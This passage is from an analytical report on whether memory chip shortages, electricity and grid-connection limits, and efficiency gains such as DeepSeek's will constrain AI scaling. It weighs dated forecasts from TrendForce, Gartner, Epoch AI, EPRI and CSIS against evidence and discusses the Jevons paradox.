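There is good reason to think the forecast is too high. On these numbers, cloud companies' memory spending would more than double in 2027. TrendForce's November forecasts imply that total memory sales will rise by only about 56 per cent, so the cloud companies would have to take a much larger share of the market. TrendForce also noted in July that some of them were already spending more cash than they brought in. The bank Macquarie puts memory at about a third of AI data-centre spending, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年*, but it also expects HBM prices to more than double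 in 2027.

### Why memory shortages usually end in gluts

Memory makers have gone through shortages before. When prices are high, they all build factories at about the same time, and the new output arrives two or three years later, when demand may have weakened. A factory costs a lot to build and comparatively little to run, so its owner keeps producing even when prices collapse. The makers then cut investment and have too little capacity when demand next rises. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst cites, says that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived.

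The argument that this boom is different rests partly on HBM. Makers of ordinary DRAM compete on price because their chips are interchangeable. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– The HBM race* describes the memory market as less cyclical than before because most HBM is not a commodity, but says the cycle still exists. Long contracts also reduce makers' risk of being left with unsold stock if customers must pay for chips they no longer want.

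In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Howell (2026) describes AI demand for HBM as reshaping the memory market but also raises the risk of overcapacity. Overcapacity is possible even if AI has reshaped the market, because contracts cover only part of the makers' output and customers in financial trouble may try to renegotiate. Makers can also switch production back to ordinary DRAM, so a fall in HBM demand would spread to the rest of the market as the shortage did.

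The flash memory market is already following the pattern of earlier cycles. In July 2026 TrendForce expected flash supply to loosen in the second half of 2027. By November it expected the change sooner, forecasting that contract prices would fall by up to 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2027 and keep falling after that. UDN's *中系CSP下修訂單 2027年NAND Flash供需將反轉走跌* reports that spot prices had recently dropped more than 20 per cent. Flash makers were expanding while Chinese cloud companies cut orders and phone companies used less storage in each device.

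This should make DRAM forecasters cautious, but it doesn't prove that DRAM will follow flash. Flash makers have no product like HBM taking up their wafers, and North American companies replaced the cancelled Chinese orders for DRAM but not for flash. The problem is more immediate for Micron, because its forecast of much tighter supply covered storage as well as memory.

### What would settle the forecasts

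TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 per cent in the second and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Compounded, those increases would leave prices 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. A week later, the firm said prices might be flat in the second half, which would put the total increase near the lower end of that range.

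| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group's chairman: shortage through 2030 | Makers still ration DRAM in late 2028, with new factories in full production | DRAM prices fall for several quarters and unsold stock builds up by the end of 2028 |
| Analysts cited by Nikkei Asia: 60% of HBM demand met | At the end of 2027, chip designers have finished processors waiting for HBM | HBM makers have unsold stock or cut prices in late 2027 |
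| Micron: 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | Delivery times lengthen and customers receive a smaller share of their orders | Customers receive full orders and spot prices fall below contract prices |
| Team Group: worst until mid-2027, balance no earlier than late 2028 | Shortages ease after June 2027 but continue into the second half of 2028 | Supply catches up before July 2028, or the shortage gets worse after mid-2027 |
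| Sigmaintell: gap narrows in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 | Delivery times shorten and the spot premium shrinks during 2027 | Buyers receive a smaller share of their orders in 2027 than in 2026 |

At the end of 2028, it will still be too early to judge Sigmaintell's possible pullback in 2029 or the last two years of the SK chairman's forecast. Micron's forecast is hard to judge because "tighter" could refer to prices, inventories or unfilled orders, which may not move together. It may never be clear whether the 60 per cent estimate was right, since nobody can directly observe how much HBM would have sold if there had been enough.

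DRAM prices could also fall because AI companies spend less, even if the new factories are late. In that case the forecasts of a long shortage would be wrong, but the makers would have been right about how slowly supply could grow. Production figures would help show whether more supply or less demand had lowered prices. If output rises quickly and AI companies keep buying more, the factories have caught up. If AI companies cancel data centres while memory is still expensive, and blame its cost, the shortage will have slowed scaling.

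## Electricity and grid connections as the predicted limit

A developer that has bought processors and memory still needs a site with enough electricity to run them, and such sites now need a great deal. Stargate, a campus in Abilene, Texas, that will train OpenAI's models, should draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at its peak. That is about as much as 313,000 American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

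### Yearly energy, peak power and permission to connect

Warnings about electricity often confuse yearly energy use, peak power and permission to connect at a particular place.

American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of national demand, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A site drawing 1 GW continuously would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, only about 0.2 per cent of national demand in 2023.

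Meeting peak demand is harder, because a grid needs enough working power stations in its busiest hour, which may be on a still winter evening. Planners therefore count only the share of each plant's capacity they can rely on at such times. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 95 per cent for nuclear plants, 84 per cent for coal, 78 per cent for gas, 34 per cent for onshore wind and 13 per cent for solar. A utility would therefore need about 1.1 GW of gas, 2.5 GW of onshore wind or 6.5 GW of solar to replace a 1 GW coal plant.

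American nameplate generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, but CSIS estimated that reliable capacity stagnated and may have fallen, because wind and solar replaced coal. CSIS used the percentages that PJM, a grid operator, applies to each type of power plant to calculate how much of its capacity is reliable. The national estimate is rough, since every grid operator uses its own percentages.

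Even a region with spare power may be unable to deliver it to a new site. When xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (MW) from the grid. Its first 100,000 processors needed about 150 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI. Those 150 MW were about 5 per cent of the local utility's peak demand. The obstacle was the site's grid connection, which xAI had to wait for the utility to upgrade.

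### Why the queue is so long

A developer who wants to connect a data centre or a power plant files a request with the grid operator and joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project added. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to continue. In a further study, the operator determines how the project will physically connect and what that will cost. If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement with the operator and the utility starts building.

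Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Large consumers wait in a separate queue that works in much the same way. CSIS puts the wait at up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market.

The rules encourage developers to file more requests than they need. Operators mostly handle requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, while a developer can't know the cost or delay at a site without applying. Suppose a developer thinks each of three sites has a one-in-three chance of a quick, affordable connection. One request gives a 33 per cent chance of success, and three give about 70 per cent:

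1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

A developer that wants one data centre may file three connection requests as insurance, and the grid operator then has to study all three. Longer waits make the extra requests more useful to developers, so the queue grows further. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they have filed in the United States since 2000.

Withdrawals can also force operators to redo their studies of later projects, because operators assume in those studies that the upgrades for earlier projects will go ahead. In an extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and proof of land, and by studying projects in groups.

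The queue for grid connections is a poor forecast of demand. In October 2025 developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas, where total demand had never exceeded 85.9 GW. But planners in Texas can't dismiss the queue, because even if 72 per cent of those requests fell away, the remaining 40 GW would be nearly half the grid's record demand.

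### Turbines, transformers and power lines

Developers with a signed agreement still have to wait for equipment. Builders can finish a gas power station in as little as a year, but CSIS found that the main turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028. A developer ordering in 2025 could expect power in 2030 or later. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives typical waits of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for reciprocating engines, which resemble very large car engines and come in smaller units than the turbines.

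Data centres need transformers because long-distance lines carry electricity at a higher voltage than data centres use. Estimates of the wait for transformers differ. Foley & Lardner gives one to three years for large ones. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, gives four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. The estimates may refer to different sizes of transformer or different dates. On either estimate, ordering late can delay an otherwise finished site.

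Utilities and their suppliers had little reason to prepare for growth in demand from AI. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, and a utility that builds for an AI company risks the demand disappearing or the customer going bankrupt.

The United States has built gas plants much faster in the past. Developers added more than 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, while 2025 estimates of planned additions by 2030 ranged from 30 to 70 GW. Suppliers could presumably expand again if they expected demand to last, but not within a year.

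Transmission lines can take longer because they cross many owners' land and sometimes several states. According to CSIS, PJM has approved the Piedmont Reliability Project in Maryland, which would help carry power from Pennsylvania to Northern Virginia's data centres, but the line faces political opposition in the state. Even the largest American lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a single 10 GW campus would need more than one.

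### What the forecasters predicted

Executives were describing a shortage before analysts put dates on it. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that "we would probably build out bigger clusters than we currently can" if Meta could get the energy, but he gave no date or amount. In 2024 John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, the largest American utility, said some places could readily support a 1 GW data centre, but 5 GW would "take some work".

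The best-known forecast with specific dates came from the research firm Gartner (2024). In November 2024 it predicted that power shortages would limit the growth of new data centres from 2026 and leave 40 per cent of existing AI data centres "operationally constrained" by 2027. Gartner expected the shortages to last for years because new power plants and lines take years to build, and it expected electricity prices to rise as data-centre operators outbid other customers.

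Gartner supported this with an estimate that AI servers would need 500 terawatt-hours a year in 2027, 2.6 times the 2023 level. That is equivalent to an average draw of 57 GW, but a yearly total does not show whether a particular grid can serve a particular site. The estimate also implies that AI servers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than American data centres used for all purposes that year. AI was only a small fraction of data-centre demand at the time, so Gartner's figure probably includes much besides AI.

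Other well-known figures are projections of demand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. If that continued, Epoch AI wrote, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW. xAI expected Colossus to draw 300 MW from the grid by autumn 2025, and doubling that five times gives a similar figure, 9.6 GW. PYMNTS emphasized a shortage in its article *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. But 9 GW of demand causes a shortage only if suppliers can't meet it, and a projection of demand doesn't show whether they can.

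In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI worked out the demand in more detail. A training run needs less power if its chips are more efficient or if it lasts longer, so

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

With compute growing fourfold a year, runs lengthening by 26 per cent and chips becoming 40 per cent more efficient, power grows by a factor of 4/(1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. EPRI expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, because many already lasted over 100 days and a developer that trains for too long ends up with an outdated model. It assumed efficiency gains of 33 to 52 per cent a year. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, power would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold.

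The largest training runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, and the published forecast for 2030 was 4 to 16 GW. EPRI acknowledged, as a weakness in the method, that developers who can't make runs longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. Epoch AI also wrote that it had not modelled the limits on supply in detail and that growth on this scale might not be feasible.

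Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, about two years earlier than EPRI thought it might reach that level. The starting point is also uncertain. EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 30 GW worldwide for the last quarter of that year. If the United States had half of that, as EPRI's projection assumed, its capacity was 15 GW, three times EPRI's figure from a few months earlier. Most of that gap must come from different counting methods.

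| Forecaster | Forecast | Effect on scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Shortages limit new data centres from 2026 and constrain 40% of existing AI sites by 2027 | Slower growth, by an unstated amount |
| Epoch AI | Largest system needs 9 GW in 2030 | None predicted; extends a trend |
| EPRI | Largest training runs draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030 | None predicted; supply not modelled in detail |
| Anthropic | American AI needs at least 50 GW by 2028 | None predicted; says meeting the need will be hard |
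| ERCOT, cited by Works in Progress | Texas can't meet peak demand in summer 2028 | None predicted; concerns the whole grid |

None of these forecasts predicts a halt to scaling. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling estimated that a training run in 2030 would need over 5 GW of power, and concluded that growth could continue until then.

### How large the sites have become

A site of the 1 GW size Ketchum discussed now exists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW.

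These figures cover only the computing hardware. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment add roughly 20 to 40 per cent at the peak. At 40 per cent, Abilene needs about 1.15 GW in total, close to the 1.2 GW that OpenAI had planned for the site by 2026. The estimates rely on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

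According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. At those rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rises by about 43 per cent. Epoch AI separately estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more efficient each year, which makes both trends more believable.

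Construction plans for 2028 fall short of the past trend. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW in May 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of projects, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of that year. The gap could be an early sign of a slowdown, but the list includes only sites where construction has begun. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, so the list may be missing a larger site that builders have yet to start.

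Even if the record is only 2.26 GW in mid-2028, it would reach 9 GW by mid-2030 if it doubled each year. The 2025 projection assumed that growth rate, so it is still possible, though this doesn't establish whether a grid could supply such a site.

### Gas turbines and batteries instead of waiting

Some developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own electricity. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines in Memphis while it waited to be connected. It rented portable generators that cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power station.

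Paying extra for electricity makes sense because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At the prices in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 10 GW cluster needs about $90 billion of buildings and $150 billion of servers, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Electricity for one gigawatt running all year costs about $1.4 billion at the average American household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the servers last five years, those in each gigawatt lose about $3 billion in value every year, even if they sit idle. A developer could pay three times the household price for electricity and still do better than if it left its servers idle for a year.

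On-site gas is harder to use at a larger scale, because a plant of several gigawatts needs a major pipeline and its turbines come from the same overbooked factories. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, and described off-grid generation as a stopgap. ExxonMobil had by then announced 1.5 GW of off-grid gas generation for data centres, probably in Texas, but had not named a data centre that would use it. Meta's 2 GW site in Louisiana will have two large gas plants beside it. Works in Progress reports that 62 per cent of data centres are considering off-grid power, including many that only want a more reliable supply.

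Grids are sized for a few peak hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time, so they could supply more demand if some of it were flexible. Norris and colleagues (2025) estimated that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption for the equivalent of 22 hours a year, or 0.25 per cent of the time. Both Epoch AI and Works in Progress cite this estimate, which is higher than the 50 GW that EPRI thought American AI might need by 2030.

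A data centre could pause its work in those hours or switch to batteries. Works in Progress puts the cost of four-hour batteries at $1,300 per kilowatt, so full backup for a 1 GW site would cost $1.3 billion, about 5 per cent of the cost of the site and its servers. But the 76 GW is spread over much of the country, and a developer can use it only where the operator agrees to connect flexible customers early and the local lines can carry the load for the rest of the year.

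### Training one model at many sites

A developer could also split a training run between sites that each have some spare power. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity. Such plants can be idle most of the time. One in Maryland runs only at peak hours, so it produces 2 per cent of what it could in a year.

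Each site would train a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, as Megatron-Turing's developers did with their eight copies, and exchange its parameter changes with the other sites after every batch. The exchange takes time because signals have to travel round the network and because the links can carry only so much data each second. Epoch AI assumed 4,800 kilometres of fibre, a model of 72 trillion parameters and links carrying 6 million billion bits a second. At two bytes per parameter,

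time = 0.024 s + (72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) / (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.22 s

The sites would need about 4.8 seconds to process each batch. If they stopped processing while they exchanged data, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days. In 100 days the cluster could carry out 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run. Fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, under 0.2 per cent of the price of the buildings and servers.

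Developers have split training between sites only at a much smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. The model Epoch AI imagined is about 200 times larger than Nvidia's. It would also read 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the effective stock of human text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. However, Epoch AI deliberately chose pretraining as a hard test. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data need less communication, so they are easier to spread out.

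Epoch AI concluded that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. The network calculation supports this, but permits are a bigger difficulty than fibre. A developer would have to deal with many utilities and state governments at once, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power. The idle gas plants are also part of the reserve that grids keep for peak hours. The 23 sites would have to cut their use at those times, so their 10 GW probably overlaps with Norris and colleagues' 76 GW.

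### Where the shortage did slow construction

NYU DRI reports that developers planned 12 GW of new American data-centre capacity for 2026, and that nearly half of it faces delays or cancellation, mainly for lack of electrical equipment. That could be almost 6 GW, about twice the computing hardware at the three largest AI sites combined. But the figure combines short delays with cancellations, and it covers all data centres, not just those used for AI. Spending on data-centre construction up to April 2026 was still nearly four times the pace of a year earlier.

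Ohio's high-voltage lines attract data centres, but the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections because its grid could not absorb them. The predicted power limit came true for developers planning sites on its grid, but those that train models can build elsewhere because training doesn't have to happen close to users. CSIS describes training projects moving to states like Louisiana and Mississippi, which previously had almost no data centres.

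Other electricity customers have also paid for the shortage. In 2025 suppliers in PJM's area spent $14.7 billion at auction on generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy enough to cover projected demand. Works in Progress estimates that the bill would have been 63 per cent lower if 30 per cent of the renewable projects waiting in PJM's queue had been connected. Rising bills give residents a reason to oppose data centres, besides any objections to power lines and turbines near their homes.

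Because of these delays, companies probably have less computing power than they would otherwise have had. The largest training runs may still have grown, because companies can give those runs their best sites and make customers or smaller experiments wait, since that work can run in many places.

### Too little generation, or too little delivery?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Its main evidence is that developers will pay almost anything to get power quickly, and that the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. It adds that the country has effectively no spare generating capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply in the same region. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity, but that the rules of the grid-connection queue prevent data centres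 from getting it.

CSIS and Works in Progress disagree less than they appear to, because CSIS counts capacity at the peak, when there is little to spare, while Works in Progress mostly counts capacity during the rest of the year. A data centre that draws full power during a heatwave needs new power stations, but one that switches to batteries for a few hours may need only a connection. Texas offers some support for reform, because ERCOT connects power plants before all the upgrades are ready, tells them to cut output when lines are full, and has a faster-moving queue than any other American operator.

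Works in Progress is the better guide to the next few years, since changing the rules for flexible customers is faster than building power stations. Its claim that generation is not the problem becomes weaker towards 2030. CSIS cites a projection that over 80 GW of new data centres could open in the United States by then. That is slightly more than the 76 GW the grid could accommodate with flexible demand, and factories and electric cars will need power too. Works in Progress itself reports that PJM failed to buy enough capacity and that Texas expects a shortfall in 2028.

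CSIS's stronger claim, that electricity limits AI more than chips do, is doubtful. OpenAI funded the paper and would benefit from the faster permits and federal help the paper recommends. The evidence about unpowered chips also dates from 2025, before the steepest rise in memory prices. If electricity had clearly been the tighter limit since then, companies would have had little reason to pay record prices for memory for servers they couldn't switch on. They may have been buying for sites due to open later, but chips lose value so quickly that companies could hardly do that for long.

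Better data on idle chips would help, because Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide counts chips in warehouses the same as chips in use. Epoch AI bases the estimate on the number of chips sold and adds an allowance for cooling and other equipment.

### Whether anyone can check Gartner's 40 per cent

Gartner's forecast that power shortages would limit growth from 2026 has partly come true. Utilities have turned data centres away and projects are late, though the largest sites have kept growing quickly. The 40 per cent figure is much harder to judge, because Gartner's public announcement doesn't define "operationally constrained". "By 2027" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year, so the forecast may be due within weeks or in more than a year.

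A narrow definition of a constrained data centre covers only sites with servers that they can't switch on for lack of power. A broad definition would also cover any site that runs on temporary turbines, has postponed an expansion or reduces its load in peak hours. Under the broad definition, a site that accepts 22 hours of reduced power a year to open two years sooner would count towards the 40 per cent, even though the arrangement allowed it to grow faster.

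Nobody publishes the measurements needed for the narrow definition either. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site could draw, not how much it does, and operators have little reason to disclose idle servers. Outsiders could test a forecast of the share of AI data centres above a certain size that will leave installed servers unpowered for at least, say, three months of 2027. They can't confirm or refute Gartner's 40 per cent figure unless Gartner publishes a definition and a list of the sites it counted.

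## DeepSeek, efficiency gains and the Jevons paradox

Forecasts of a chip or power shortage depend on how much computing each AI task needs, and in January 2025 investors feared it might be much less than they had assumed. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and had reported spending only $5.6 million to train the model R1 was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing the company's market value by $589 billion. This was the biggest one-day loss for any company ever, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

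Shares in some power companies fell even further. Vistra, which owns power stations, dropped 28 per cent and its rival Constellation 21 per cent, according to Energy Connects' *DeepSeek’s Promise of Energy Efficiency Darkens Power Stocks* (2025). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Utility Dive, said that AI made up about three quarters of the growth in American electricity demand in most projections, and that DeepSeek's success called those projections into question.

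### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 processors, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with American export rules. Training took 2.788 million processor-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

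The reported number of processor hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the reported hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each processor, the same speed that Meta achieved with its largest Llama 3 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's hours with Meta's 30.84 million, which is eleven times as many. Meta's model also uses eleven times as many parameters per token, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates V3's cost from ordinary scaling formulas and concludes that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws.

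Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of this one training run with a rival's total spending. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, put the cost at 3 to 5 per cent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop o1. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He added that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, for a few tens of millions of dollars.

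Open developers leave out similar costs when they quote a single price. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that training its 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, at the same $2 an hour, but warns that pretraining hours exclude much of the surrounding work. For instance, in one later stage the developers trained four versions side by side to find the best setting.

Amodei also argued that V3 continued an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, which made DeepSeek "on-trend at best". A rough calculation suggests DeepSeek did slightly better than that. At that rate, GPT-4's cost of about $100 million would have fallen to roughly $9 million in the 21 months before V3 came out, and V3 cost less than that and was a better model than the original GPT-4. However, OpenAI's figure may cover more than a final training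 run, which would make DeepSeek's improvement look larger than it was. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but he was right that the cost reduction was fairly ordinary, even though investors had treated it as a revolution.

### Jevons's argument and the elasticity of demand

On the day of the crash, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the panic by posting "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). He predicted that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. Microsoft rents out computing power, so he had good reason to hope for this.

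Jevons made the argument about coal in 1865, in the same book where he warned that cheap coal would run out. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he argued that economical engines would increase the use of fuel. He told people who expected them to reduce it that "the very contrary is the truth". One of his examples was the Scottish iron industry, which cut the coal it burned per ton of iron by more than two thirds between 1830 and 1863, while its total coal use rose tenfold.

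The modern version takes only a line of algebra. Suppose developers learn to get e times as much AI work from each chip (e is simply the efficiency factor here, not the mathematical constant), and the price of that work falls to 1/e of its old level. How strongly buyers respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, η. If η is constant, they buy e^η times as much work. Each unit of work needs only 1/e as many chips, so

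change in chip use = e^η / e = e^(η − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, e = 10:

| Elasticity η | AI work bought | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5x | half as many |
| 1.0 | 10x | the same |
| 1.3 | 20x | twice as many |

Nadella's prediction of soaring use could therefore have come true while Nvidia's sales collapsed. If efficiency rises tenfold and the elasticity is 0.7, people buy five times as much AI work but need half the chips. Jevons's paradox requires an elasticity above 1, and the investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that it was below 1. *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, sets out the same condition and calls the idea that demand for AI would respond that strongly "at best, questionable".

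Economists call the extra consumption a rebound. In the first row of the table, buyers could have saved 90 per cent of the chips but saved only 50 per cent, so the rebound offset four ninths of the possible saving. A rebound larger than the whole saving is called backfire, or the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, after two economists who revived Jevons's idea around 1980. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) describes a long dispute between writers who think backfire is inevitable and others who deny it happens. According to the formula, neither camp can be right about every product. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) says that any direct rebound requires elastic demand. That condition is too strict, because even buyers who respond weakly to price use a little more when it falls.

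The formula also assumes that the price falls as much as the need for the resource. That is roughly true of a method like DeepSeek's, which saves processor-hours and therefore the chips, buildings and electricity needed to supply them, but much less true of a chip that saves only electricity. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of AI work, a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency lowers the price by 18 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, demand for AI work would rise by only about 30 per cent, and total electricity use would fall by 87 per cent.

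If chips are already scarce, buyers can't respond to an efficiency gain by using more of them, so the price of a chip changes until demand matches supply. On the same assumptions, the price changes by a factor of e^((η − 1)/η), where e is the efficiency gain and η is the elasticity of demand. A tenfold gain would make chips about 70 per cent more expensive if the elasticity were 1.3, and about 63 per cent cheaper if it were 0.7.

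### What happened to demand

Despite fears that demand for chips would collapse, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

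Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared demand for tokens with the hardware available to produce them. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of its newest chips, which provided roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculated how fast these chips could generate tokens if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The calculation accounts for the arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of memory, and Epoch AI adjusted it to fit 111 measured runs of a similar model.

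| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Capacity, in tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. There was plenty of capacity for short questions, but possibly not enough for AI agents, which work through long tasks and need to keep long records in context. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas during busy hours.

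The growth rates matter more than these levels. Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Even if capacity were ten times demand today, the crossing-date formula gives

t = ln 10 / ln(10/3.4) ≈ 2.1 years

The tenfold figure, however, comes largely from tokens that Google and other providers had already processed, so they must have had enough hardware to process them. If hardware capacity for a given model grew 3.4-fold while the number of tokens grew tenfold, providers must have made up the remaining factor of about three in other ways, possibly by using smaller models, better software, or chips that had been idle or busy with other work. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and that price cuts and efficiency gains affected demand. Some of the growth that seems to threaten a shortage was therefore possible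 only because AI had become more efficient.

Hardware has also improved in ways that raw computing power doesn't measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power. The agent figure is based on an index that also covers memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A given amount of computing power could therefore run almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, a tenfold surplus would last about three years, compared with about two if capacity grew 2.6-fold.

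Agents use up part of this gain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, explains that agents' long conversations fill up high-bandwidth memory, so providers have to move some of the stored data to ordinary memory and disks. This adds to demand for the memory chips that were already in short supply.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Demand for AI computing grew after a large gain in efficiency, but that doesn't prove Nadella right. Suppose other causes would have multiplied demand for AI work by a factor a in a year even at the old price. Chip use then changes by

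a × e^(η − 1)

If chip use grows 2.5-fold while efficiency grows fourfold, an elasticity of 1.3 implies that other causes multiplied demand by 1.6, and an elasticity of 0.7 implies that they multiplied it by 3.8. Both cases produce the same growth in chip use, but the efficiency gain increased chip use by half in the first and reduced it by a third in the second. Jevons's iron example is ambiguous in the same way. Railway companies were buying enormous amounts of iron in those years and would have bought much of it even if the ironmakers had wasted more coal.

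There were many other causes in AI as well. Models became more capable, so people used them for work that earlier models could not do at any price. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion construction programme, days before the crash, so they can't have planned it in response. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent usage by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Those researchers presumably don't pay these prices, so better agents explain the increase more easily than cheaper ones.

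Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that studies of AI's environmental impact focus too much on direct effects, such as data centres' electricity use, and neglect what companies and customers do with the savings from efficiency. They warn that efficiency alone can't guarantee lower consumption, because consumption also depends on business incentives, regulation and social habits. This is a good argument against assuming that efficiency will solve the problem, but the paper gives no value for the elasticity, so it can't show that a particular improvement increased the use of chips or electricity.

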